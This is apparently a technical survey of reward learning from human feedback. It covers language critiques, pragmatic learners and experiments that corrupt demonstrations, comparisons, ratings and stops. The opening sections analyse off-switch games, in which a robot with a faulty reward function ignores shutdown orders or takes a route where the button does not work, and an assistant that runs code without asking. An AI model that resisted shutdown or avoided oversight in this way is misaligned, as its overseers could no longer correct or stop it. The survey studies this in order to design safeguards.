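In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to gain 2 points or lose 50. Only the person knows which outcome the risky action would have. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it scores the bad outcome as a gain of 54 points. In 5 per cent of games, a faulty robot takes the risky action and loses 50 points, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points per game. Since no game can gain more than 2 points, the average is negative whatever the person does.

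Giving the robot the option to shut down doesn't help. The faulty robot assigns a value of either 2 or 54 points to carrying on and 0 to shutting down. However uncertain it is between 2 and 54, carrying on scores higher, so it treats an order to shut down as a mistake and doesn't obey.

Forcing the robot to shut down on command helps, because the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This gains 0.9 points per game on average. But the faulty robot will take a route on which the button doesn't work if one is available.

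Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it expects to lose from shutdown makes it indifferent, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button will lead it to avoid the button.

He also found a case in which the test for missing features fails. If the robot's software records two actions as the same one but always performs the worse of them, the robot will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly and will pass the test. It will then do the wrong thing indefinitely, and if the better action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

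Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, which is harder to ensure. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee this kind of cooperation in every environment where a robot could shut down, tamper with its own rewards or cause a catastrophe. It proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the task counts only after the safety requirements are met.

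### When the person and the robot see different things

Even a robot with the right reward function and a perfectly rational supervisor may have a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

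| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code loses 1 point on average, and accept on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The average result is 1 point. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running old code without asking and asking only about modern code.

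Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always ask without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. If the person has nothing to add, the assistant never needs to ask. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, and the average rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send the person a few more messages can also make it ask less, but if it can share everything it knows, it can always ask without loss.

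These plans maximise the payoff in the table, which may leave out things people care about, such as whether anyone asked them first. The results also assume that asking carries no penalty and that both sides know exactly how the game works. If the person ignores what the assistant's decision to ask reveals, giving them more information can lower the payoff.

*Human Control* (2023) includes a more reassuring theorem, which gives conditions under which a system that learns people's values will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. One condition is that the person never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed. Another is that the system knows what the person can observe.

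The second condition matters for learning from stops too. In the file example, a person with version 1.0 who can't see the code will refuse old code that would have gained them 3 points. If the assistant assumes they saw the code, it will conclude that they didn't want the files deleted.

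## Do written critiques reduce the need for a human model?

A written critique can state the reason for a choice, which the learner would otherwise have to guess. The person who refused to let the assistant run its code could have written, "I can't tell what this will delete." The assistant would then have known that the person refused because of the missing information, not because of the files.

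Written critiques help most when two possible reasons always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person prefers the large red one. If they choose it 90 per cent of the time, the weights on size and redness must add up to 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model, but no number of these comparisons can show how to divide the 2.2 between them.

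| What the person cares about | Weight on size | Weight on redness | Chance of choosing large red over small blue | Chance of choosing large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Both equally | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| Colour | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

If the person adds "because it's larger", the learner can rule out the last row. But ruling out the middle row requires an assumption about how people talk. Taken literally, the remark means only that size mattered, so colour may have mattered too. A learner that interprets the remark pragmatically also considers what else the person could have said, and concludes that they would have mentioned colour if they had cared about it. People often make this kind of inference. When someone says they ate some of the cookies, listeners usually assume they didn't eat them all.

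A critique therefore removes some guesses about the person's reasons and adds others about their use of words.

### Praise, instructions and descriptions

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied what people write when nobody restricts them. They paired up 208 people to play a game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. The other, who knew what each shape was worth, then sent feedback by chat. Each pair played ten rounds. The feedback contained an evaluation such as "Good job" in 63 per cent of rounds, a description such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34 per cent, and an instruction such as "Top left would have been better" in 6 per cent. (Some simulations use the label "descriptive" for feedback that contains no language at all.)

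The researchers' learner scores the tone of each remark and assumes that

tone = sum of the reward weights of the features the remark refers to + random error

Different kinds of remark refer to different features. An evaluation such as "Good job" refers to everything the robot has just collected, so the learner can't tell which shape earned the praise. An instruction refers to the objects in the corner it mentions. A description refers only to the features it names, which makes it the most useful in new situations. When a pragmatic version of the learner received only one kind of remark and was tested on 100 new levels, it earned 58 per cent of the highest possible score from descriptions, 50 per cent from evaluations and 32 per cent from instructions.

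The pragmatic version adds two assumptions to the literal one. It treats a remark with no clear tone, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowers its estimate of every feature the teacher leaves out. In a live test with 148 new teachers, the literal learner earned 35 per cent of the highest possible score and the pragmatic learner earned 43 per cent. Human learners had earned 44 per cent, but they had the advantage of seeing their own scores.

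The added assumptions can also mislead the learner. If a teacher praises pink squares and forgets to mention pink triangles, the pragmatic learner will undervalue the triangles. Sumers and colleagues kept messages from teachers who had misunderstood the game or written something irrelevant, but they did not measure how much harm those messages did.

They also trained a small neural network to predict rewards directly from people's messages, without rules about language. It scored 35 per cent in the live test, about the same as the literal learner. It handled negative descriptions badly because few teachers had written any. It also did much better with remarks from many teachers than with remarks from one, which suggests that individual habits of speech could make it less accurate.

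### Advice for now or for later

An instruction can be the best thing to say and still teach very little. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A green mushroom is worth 2 points, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and a plain cap changes nothing. The tourist picks one of the three different mushrooms in each patch.

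Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a plain blue one. The guide can make one remark, and the tourist takes it literally. If an instruction names a mushroom that isn't there, the tourist picks at random. The table shows the tourist's average points, assuming they choose with β = 3, as in the study.

| Remark | First patch | Each later patch | Total over 2 patches | Total over 4 patches |
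|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 2.46 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.61 | 3.16 |

The instruction is best for one patch, the remark about spots is best for two, and mentioning green is best for four, even though the first patch has no green mushrooms.

In the study, 99 people acted as guides, each advising 28 tourists who were visiting one, two or four patches. The guides chose their remarks from menus rather than writing their own. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, roughly in line with the calculation.

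A pragmatic learner can use this pattern. It assumes that a guide picks a remark with a probability proportional to exp(β · usefulness), where

usefulness = (1/H) · reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in later patches

and H is the number of patches the guide has in mind. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with the possible remarks as the choice set. The learner then works backwards from the remark to the values of the colours and patterns. It can get H wrong, just as a learner can misjudge how far ahead a demonstrator is looking.

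| How the learner read the guides' remarks | Average reward in later patches |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatically, knowing the true H | 0.93 |
| Pragmatically, inferring H from the remark | 0.94 |

This directly tests a wrong human model for language, and the losses were small. The two learners that assumed a fixed H were wrong about it for about two thirds of the remarks, but they did better than the one that read remarks literally. Inferring H worked slightly better than knowing it, because people did not follow the theory exactly. Sumers and colleagues also varied the assumed β from 1 to 10. The learner that inferred H did best at about 3 or 4, and its average never fell below 0.85. Underestimating β did slightly more harm than overestimating it, the reverse of what Ghosal and colleagues found.

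Compared with literal reading, pragmatic reading (with H inferred) gained 0.42 points per instruction but lost 0.07 per description, which the averages don't show. The learner assumed that guides would exaggerate when it helped the tourist, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. The guides nearly always told the truth, so the learner discounted accurate statements. Reading instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.98.

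The guides may have been honest partly because the researchers screened out people who chose false values on test questions. Participants could also look up the value of every feature at any time. The experiment therefore tested wrong assumptions about truthful, well-informed speakers, but not the effect of wrong remarks.

The earlier chat experiment gave the opposite result for descriptions, which benefited most from pragmatic reading. This is probably because those teachers wrote fragments such as "pink circles", which mean little until the reader infers the rest, whereas the menus produced complete statements such as "spots are worth 1".

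### When the person isn't trying to teach

Pragmatic reading assumes that people choose their words to inform the learner. Someone who writes "the introduction is too long" in a hurry may not have read the rest, but a pragmatic learner would infer that they had no other complaints.

Milli and Dragan studied this risk using demonstrations, not language. They proved that a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person does at least as well as one that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher. The proof has two steps. First, a literal robot, which expects ordinary behaviour, is best suited to an ordinary person, so it does at least as well with them as a robot that expects a teacher. Second, the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher adjusts their behaviour to help it.

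In the example of the walker and the grass, suppose the robot again starts at even odds that walking on the grass is allowed. After watching the person, it can cross the grass, which gains 3 points if that is allowed and loses 1 if not, or go round for 0. When the person takes the pavement, the literal robot still puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three, so it crosses, while the robot that expects a teacher goes round.

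| | Person is just walking | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects an ordinary walker | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot expects a teacher | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The literal robot has the better worst case, as the theorem requires. But the theorem compares final scores, not the loss from each mistake. In this example, mistaking a teacher for a walker loses 0.5 points compared with the right assumption, while mistaking a walker for a teacher loses 0.25. If more than a third of people are teaching, the robot that expects a teacher does better on average.

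The evidence from real people favours the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people moving through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some were just earning points, while others knew that another person would learn from their route. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that modelled them as teachers did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference could be due to chance. Only 70 per cent of those trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of an ordinary person. In simulations, that mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that modelled people as teachers to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal one. This drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

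The mushroom study can't show whether written feedback carries the same risk, because the researchers asked every guide to be helpful. Chatbot users get no such instructions, and many are probably just venting or want a different answer.

### Adding a reason to a comparison

Hwang and colleagues tested how much a stated reason helps when features are confounded, as size and colour were in the box example. Their method represents each trajectory as a list of numbers and the reason as a direction in the same space. It then splits the reward:

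reward = part that lies along the reason + part at right angles to it

The method trains the part along the stated reason to explain the person's choice. A strict version also requires the other part to be equal for both trajectories. This is an extreme form of pragmatic reading, because it assumes that only the stated reason affected the choice. A looser version requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference between the trajectories than everything else does.

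In one set of simulated tasks, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always the same colour within each task. In another set, the background colour indicated which trajectory was better. The researchers then reversed the colours and measured how often each reward model still ranked pairs correctly.

| Task with colours reversed | Comparisons only | With reasons, strict version | With reasons, looser version |
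|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 60% | 82% | 63% |
| Placing a cube | 82% | 94% | 81% |
| Picking up a cube, from images | 17% | 71% | 43% |
| Pushing a cube, from images | 67% | 99% | 93% |
| Pushing, with a misleading background | 37% | 71% | 79% |
| Pushing near a wall, with a misleading background | 23% | 76% | 90% |

The strict version did better in the cube tasks, where size was the only reason for any choice. The looser version did better in the background tasks, where each choice could have one of four or five reasons. The strict assumption was wrong there because the trajectories also differed in ways the stated reason did not mention. Reasons did not always help. After training on four cube tasks without images, the strict version was right 86 per cent of the time on pulling, compared with 91 per cent for comparisons alone.

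A program generated all the preferences and reasons. In the background tasks, its probability of choosing a factor as the reason rose exponentially with that factor's contribution to the preference, so the simulated people usually named what mattered most. When Hwang and colleagues used 16 wordings of the same reason, accuracy on the picking task rose slightly, from 82 to 87 per cent. Removing three quarters of the reasons lowered it only to 78 per cent. They did not test false reasons and acknowledge that the method assumes reliable ones.

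In the first example, a false reason could mislead the learner. Suppose someone always goes by colour but says they chose the box for its size, perhaps because that sounds more sensible. Using the comparisons alone, a learner that divides the 2.2 points evenly between size and colour would predict equal odds of the person choosing a large blue box or a small red one. If it relies on the stated reason, it will predict that the person chooses the large blue box 90 per cent of the time, but they would actually choose it 10 per cent of the time.

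### Telling a robot what to change

People can also criticise a single trajectory without comparing it with another. In Yang, Jun and colleagues' *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people type remarks such as "move farther from the stove". The learner assumes that the person would prefer a trajectory changed in that direction to the original. This assumption is like the weak reading of a correction. The learner also makes the stronger assumption that this change would please the person more than any other they could have asked for.

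Suppose a robot loses 3 points for moving too fast and 5 for moving too close to the stove. If the person complains about the speed because they noticed it first, the weak reading is still correct, since they would prefer a slower robot. The strong reading wrongly implies that speed matters more to them than the stove.

Ten people used this method and ordinary comparisons to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. They rated the language method 23.9 per cent higher on average and spent 11.3 per cent less time on each question with it, including typing. They also rated the behaviour the robot learned with it significantly higher over the course of the study. However, more of them found comparisons convenient (eight, against six for the language method).

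Yang and colleagues did not test people who break the strong assumption. Their simulated people were more likely to mention a feature if changing it would bring a larger gain, much as the learner assumed. The learner can also misunderstand remarks. In two simulated environments, it matched them to the right direction of change 85 and 83 per cent of the time, so it got about one in six wrong even when the speaker had made no mistake.

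### When the robot explains what it doesn't know

A robot can also use words to ask people for feedback. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot tell people which part of a task it was unsure about, and the people answered with new demonstrations. A typical message was "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

The robot's human model has a separate β for each feature:

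P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · weight_i · feature_i)

A β near zero means the person wasn't paying attention to that feature, so the robot learns almost nothing about it from the demonstration. Once the laptop has been named, the robot assumes a high β for distance to the laptop and a low β for everything else in the new demonstrations. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The learned reward function improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot explained its uncertainty. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it would do. Most of the benefit of explaining came from the changed values of β. When the robot gave an explanation but treated all the demonstrations alike, the reward function got worse by 0.017. When the robot used the separate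 values of β in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly.

The explanation was still useful because it made the robot's assumption more accurate. People who heard it mostly said they concentrated on the feature it named, and they controlled the other features less consistently. As in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the researchers changed people's behaviour to fit the human model.

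In Merker and colleagues' study with people, the explanation always named the right feature. If it had named the wrong one, the robot would have ignored new evidence about the feature it needed to learn and trusted the old demonstrations that did not account for it.

### When a language model interprets the critique

*Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, describes imitation learning from language feedback, an early method in which a language model revises its answer in response to a person's written critique and then trains on the revision. The method has no formula for how people write critiques, but it still involves a human model, because the language model has to decide what the person meant. If someone writes "too long" and the model cuts a safety warning, training will make it more likely to leave out such warnings. The training loss won't reveal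 the mistake, because it measures only how well the model reproduces the revision.

Some newer robots also use language models as interpreters. In *QuickLAP*, a driver can nudge the steering wheel and say something at the same time. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to model directly how people produce free-form remarks. Instead, a language model turns each remark into a list of relevant features, a proposed change to each feature's weight and a confidence score. The learner treats the proposed change as a noisy measurement of what the driver wants. For a single feature, the method's assumptions imply that

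change in weight = (effect of the nudge + proposed change / v) / (1/s + 1/v)

where s is how freely the weight can move and v is the uncertainty that goes with the language model's confidence score.

Suppose s = 1 and a nudge that moves the car away from some cones would, on its own, raise the weight on avoiding them by 0.3. The driver also says "Stay away!", and the language model proposes raising the weight by 2. If its confidence is low (v = 10), the weight rises by 0.45. If its confidence is high (v = 0.1), the weight rises by 1.85. If the language model instead links the remark to a nearby puddle with the same high confidence, the weight on avoiding the puddle rises by about 1.8. The cones' weight barely changes, because s is tiny for any feature the language model rates as irrelevant.

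The confidence score therefore plays much the same role as β, and overconfidence is dangerous for the same reason. When the interpretation is good, the benefit can be large. In simulations of driving and of a robot arm, Abi Nader and colleagues reduced the error in the learned reward function by over 70 per cent compared with physical corrections alone or simpler ways of combining corrections with language.

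*Masked IRL* uses what the person did to interpret vague remarks. If someone says "Stay away" while guiding a robot arm around a table, a language model compares their route with the shortest one and rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the table". If several rewrites are plausible, it returns all of them. A language model then marks which measurements matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) penalise the reward function for depending on the other measurements instead of deleting them, since a single mistaken deletion would discard useful information for good. Strong evidence from the demonstrations can therefore still outweigh the language model's choice. Their method did up to 15 per cent better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

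Both methods use words mainly to identify what matters and physical feedback to show how to act on it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly proposes using language to specify the features and demonstrations to convey preferences about them. This requires less of the human model than inferring both from a remark, because "stay away from the cones" identifies the cones but doesn't specify how far away to stay.

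Errors in a language model's interpretation of critiques are harder to find than errors in a formula. Sumers and colleagues could change H or β in their pragmatic learner and measure the effect. With a language model, an engineer can read the list of features and the confidence scores, but not the assumptions about speech that produced them. The errors may also be systematic. If one language model interprets everyone's critiques and always takes "a bit slower" to mean much slower, collecting more critiques will not correct the error.

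One safeguard is to show the person the revised version and ask whether it is better than the original. The person has to make an extra judgement, but the learner gets a comparison that has a known choice set and doesn't depend on how the language model understood the critique.

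## What happens when several kinds are corrupted side by side?

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of feedback, each with its own tasks, errors and measure of loss, so we can learn little about which kind is most robust by comparing their results. Three studies, however, corrupted several kinds in the same tasks.

| | Ghosal and colleagues | *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* | *MAVRL* |
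|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds | Demonstrations, comparisons, stops | Ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, comparisons of descriptions | Comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, stops |
| Tasks | A coloured grid and a driving simulator | Six simulated walking or swimming robots, one robot arm, three driving tasks | Three small grids |
| Amount of feedback | 5 pieces | 10,000 pieces | 64 comparisons, 1 demonstration, 64 ratings, 256 stops |
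| Corruption | Wrong β, short-sightedness and other biases | Random noise at levels from 0.1 to 3.0 | Nearly random comparisons and demonstrations, noisy ratings, overly patient stops |
| Main measure | Regret | Correlation with the true reward, final performance | Final performance |
| Result | Overestimating β did harm with all three kinds. Short-sightedness left less room for comparisons to work. | Descriptions were the most stable. Ratings and comparisons lost more correlation. Demonstrations started lower and moved less. | Other kinds made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for a bad demonstration. |
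| People tested | 7 | None | None |

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also compares four kinds of feedback, but it assumes the feedback is error-free. It measures how much each kind can teach and doesn't test how well each holds up when the feedback contains mistakes.

### When the learner trusts people too much

Ghosal and colleagues used a grid of 10 by 10 squares in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each colour a number, and the learner considers 1,000 such functions. After five pieces of feedback it plans with its average estimate, and its score is

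normalised regret = 1 − (points earned − points from random moves) / (most points possible − points from random moves)

A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than moving at random.

The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule with various values of β. One learner always assumed β = 1, another knew the true value, and a third estimated it from practice tasks. When people were much less reliable than β = 1 implies, the learner that assumed 1 had far higher regret than the other two. This happened with demonstrations, comparisons and stops, so switching to another kind of feedback does not remove the need to get β roughly right. Estimating β was easy here, since the third learner's average error was about 0.05 for each kind after 20 pieces of practice feedback.

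When people were more reliable than the learner assumed, its regret was about as low as the others', although its reward estimates were less accurate. Those errors did not change its route in this grid, but they could matter in a task where the best action depends on the sizes of the rewards.

### Short-sighted people and false beliefs

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated short-sighted people for all three kinds of feedback. Short-sighted demonstrators planned with a low discount factor γ. For comparisons, the researchers applied the discount within each clip, so later steps counted for less. They discounted the reward before a stop in the same way.

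Comparisons worked over a narrower range of short-sightedness than demonstrations did, even when the learner had the exact model of the bias. Estimating β substantially reduced regret for comparisons within that range, but made little difference for stops.

This is probably because a short-sighted person's answers contain less information. Suppose one clip is better than another by one point at each of 25 steps. The table shows how much of that difference remains if the person has a β of 1.

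| Discount factor (γ) | Difference the person perceives | Chance of choosing the better clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 points | 75% |

The answers also contain almost no information about colours that appear late in a clip, because at γ = 0.5 the tenth step counts for 0.2 per cent as much as the first. Knowing the bias can't restore that missing information. A short-sighted demonstrator, by contrast, chooses again at every step, so each colour they come close to is the next square at some point.

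People may not watch clips this way. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, which would make the late steps count for more. The result is a reason to be wary of one form of short-sightedness, but it doesn't measure how people compare clips.

False beliefs about how the world works should affect some kinds of feedback more than others. Someone who underestimates how slippery the floor is will plan a poor route, but they should still be able to compare two finished routes, because they only need to look at which squares each one crossed. Ghosal and colleagues make this argument but do not test it.

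The argument depends on what people judge. If they add up the rewards in each clip, their beliefs about slipping don't affect the comparison. But if they judge the quality of the decisions, as Knox and colleagues' regret model assumes, they have to consider what else might have happened. Suppose two robots reach the goal, one along a narrow ledge and the other by a long detour. A person who overestimates the risk of slipping may consider the first robot reckless and prefer the second. The false belief biases the comparison too, even though both clips are complete.

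The researchers also tested two other biases in demonstrations. Estimating β lowered regret when simulated people cared mainly about the most rewarding moment of a route, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. When simulated people were both short-sighted and focused on the most rewarding moment, regret was 0.37 for the learner that assumed β = 1, 0.11 for the one that estimated β and 0.05 for one with the correct model of both biases. Estimating β also helped with these two biases in the driving simulator.

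Estimating β didn't help when people were extremely short-sighted (γ = 0.1) or extremely optimistic. In those cases, every candidate reward function explained their demonstrations about equally well, so no choice of β could help the learner tell the candidates apart.

### Adding noise to six kinds

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers the widest range of feedback. One type, called a description, uses no language and instead gives the learner the average reward for a group of similar moments of behaviour, such as 3 points. The researchers made 10,000 of these groups from about 500,000 moments.

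They then added random noise to each kind of feedback, using one number, β, for the noise level. This β is not the rationality coefficient, and a higher value means worse feedback. They measured how closely the learned reward followed the true one and how well a system trained on the learned reward performed.

As the noise increased, the learned reward correlated less with the true reward for most kinds of feedback. Descriptions were the most stable, while the correlations for ratings and comparisons fell more. Demonstrations started with a lower correlation and changed less.

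But correlation was a poor guide to performance. Reward functions that correlated well with the true reward produced poor walking in a four-legged robot called Ant, while some with low correlations led to nearly expert performance in a two-legged robot called Humanoid. A correlation covers every moment in a dataset, but a robot's performance depends on a small number of choices between actions.

Performance often held up even when the learned rewards became much less accurate, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise mostly corrupts the labels of nearly equal pairs, so the learner concentrates on pairs with a clear difference. They ran only three trials at each noise level, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. The order in which the kinds of feedback lost correlation does not rank them by regret.

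### One bad kind among good ones

*MAVRL* corrupted one kind of feedback at a time while the learner kept its old assumptions. It used three grids, one with a cliff, one with few rewards and one with a trap. A score of 100 is about the best possible, and 0 is what random moves earn. Each cell in the table gives the score with clean feedback, then with corrupted feedback.

| Corrupted kind | Cliff, used alone | Cliff, with the other kinds | Few rewards, used alone | Few rewards, with the other kinds | Trap, used alone | Trap, with the other kinds |
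|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 | 78 → 43 | 95 → 92 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 | 47 → 43 | 95 → 73 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 60 → 36 | 95 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 | 46 → 46 | 95 → 100 |
| All four | – | 100 → 43 | – | 100 → 50 | – | 95 → 54 |

When each kind of feedback was used alone, ratings lost the fewest points on average across the three grids (22), followed by comparisons (36), stops (42) and demonstrations (51). But ratings also started with the lowest scores. After corruption, comparisons had the highest average score (37), followed by ratings and stops (both 32) and demonstrations (23). So the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on whether an engineer cares more about a small loss or a high final score.

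Neither ranking is secure. Each corrupted score averages ten runs, and the standard errors for single kinds of feedback are between 10 and 15 points on the cliff grid and the grid with few rewards. On the grid with few rewards, the scores and standard errors suggest that each run either succeeded or failed completely. Apparently two of the ten runs succeeded with corrupted comparisons, and one of ten with corrupted demonstrations. On the trap grid, stops show no loss because all ten corrupted runs gave the same mediocre score as clean stops.

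When the learner combined all four kinds of feedback and either the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were bad, the other three kinds kept the score at 90 per cent or more of its clean value. They did not make up for a bad demonstration. On the cliff grid and the grid with few rewards, the learner would have done better with any one of the three clean kinds alone than with all three plus the bad demonstration.

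The assumed values of β probably explain how one demonstration could outweigh 384 other pieces of feedback. The learner assumed β = 10 for demonstrations and β = 5 for comparisons, and the simulated people compared clips by their average reward per step. If the learner does the same, a one-point difference in total reward between two ten-step clips becomes 0.1 points per step, and the answer changes the odds between two candidate reward functions by a factor of exp(5 × 0.1), or about 1.6. One demonstrated move that looks one point worse than the alternative can change those odds by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. It would take 20 such comparisons to cancel one such move.

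The weakness may therefore come from how heavily the learner weighted demonstrations, not from demonstrations themselves. *MAVRL* presents it as an advantage that engineers need not set a weight for each kind of feedback by hand, but an assumed β acts as a weight, and here it was wrong by a factor of 100. The researchers did not test a learner that assumed a lower β for demonstrations.

### Are equal settings equal errors?

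A fair test would corrupt each kind of feedback equally. In *MAVRL*, the corrupted comparisons and demonstrations were both close to worthless. The comparisons came from people with a β of 0.01, who pick the better of two clips 50.2 per cent of the time when the clips differ by a full point per step. The demonstrations came from people with a β of 0.1. When one of five possible moves is a point better than the rest, they choose it 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for someone moving at random.

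The corrupted stops were still informative, because the simulated supervisor stopped the system only after mistakes. But the supervisor was far more patient than the learner assumed. At a typical level of accumulated mistakes, the supervisor pressed the button 9.5 per cent of the time, while the learner expected 86 per cent. The error is therefore more like a bias than random noise, since the learner mistakes patience for approval. For ratings, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the reward of each clip. How severe this noise was depends on how much the clips' rewards differed, which the paper does not report.

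The score of 47 for corrupted comparisons on the cliff grid is puzzling, because the answers behind it were almost random. The learner would probably score about the same without any feedback. The study has no such baseline, so it is hard to say how much of any corrupted score is due to the feedback.

The amounts of feedback differed too. In another test, the researchers gave every kind 64 pieces. Having fewer stops did more harm than misreading them. Clean stops scored 17 on the cliff grid and 15 on the grid with few rewards, down from 84 and 90 with 256 pieces.

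*MAVRL* also tested each corruption at only one size, a very large one, so its results don't show whether small errors cause small losses. The paper says that combined feedback "degrades more gracefully", but that refers to a separate test in which the grid or the robot changed after training.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* varies the noise level, but the levels aren't comparable across kinds of feedback. The researchers drew each noisy rating from a bell curve centred on the original rating and cut off at 1 and 10. They altered the rewards used to make the comparisons in a similar way. The table shows the effect on the best and worst clips in a dataset, treating ratings as continuous.

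| Noise level | Average rating of the best clip | Average rating of the worst clip | Chance that the best clip wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1.8 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 78% |
| 3.0 | 5.53 | 5.47 | 51% |

At a noise level of 3.0, ratings and comparisons carry almost no useful information, while demonstrations keep much more. Demonstrations may look more stable partly because the researchers corrupted them differently. The learner treats each demonstration as better than random behaviour, and noise never reverses that preference. The researchers instead blurred the recorded positions and movements.

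Blurring a recording also leaves out the consequences of a mistake. A driver who turns too late ends up on a different road and has to find a way back, but a blurred recording still follows the expert's route. The researchers acknowledge this simplification, which they chose because it did not require new recordings.

Even when both give comparisons, two people with similar error rates can make different mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes a stochastic teacher, who follows the Bradley–Terry model (with a β of, say, 1), from a mistaken teacher, who gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate (say, 10 per cent of the time).

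| Difference between the clips | Stochastic teacher is wrong | Mistaken teacher is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 45% | 10% |
| 1 point | 27% | 10% |
| 5 points | 0.7% | 10% |

A mistaken comparison does more damage to a Bradley–Terry learner when the two options differ greatly in value, because the learner assigns a low probability to errors on such pairs. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* uses noise that mostly reverses comparisons between options close in value, and notes that this may understate the errors of real people, who also misclick and misunderstand the task.

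### Noise in place of bias

Adding random noise to feedback is a poor way to test how it holds up under bias. In the table of noisy ratings, the best clip has a higher average than the worst at every noise level, so a learner with enough ratings can still rank them correctly. A biased rater, however, may consistently put them in the wrong order.

With 10,000 pieces of feedback, the learner can average out a lot of noise. This may partly explain why descriptions stayed stable, since each one gives the reward for a single kind of moment, while a rating covers up to 50 steps at once. People would find descriptions hard to provide, because each one requires knowing the average reward of about 50 similar moments. With less feedback, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. The ranking could therefore change at the amounts of feedback people can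 realistically supply.

Of the three groups, only Ghosal and colleagues simulated several systematic biases, and they applied only one of these, short-sightedness, to more than one kind of feedback. The three studies provide little evidence about the errors that matter most for chatbots, because none of them includes a bias towards long answers, a hidden error message or a strict rater alongside a lenient one.

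### Demonstrations and corrections from an expert system

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* took its ratings, comparisons and descriptions directly from the true reward function. Its demonstrations and corrections came from trained systems that served as imperfect experts. For the simulated robot Walker2d, the four experts the researchers kept scored between 3,717 and 5,860. Demonstrations and corrections therefore contained errors even at a noise level of zero, which the researchers say helps explain why they correlated less with the true reward from the start.

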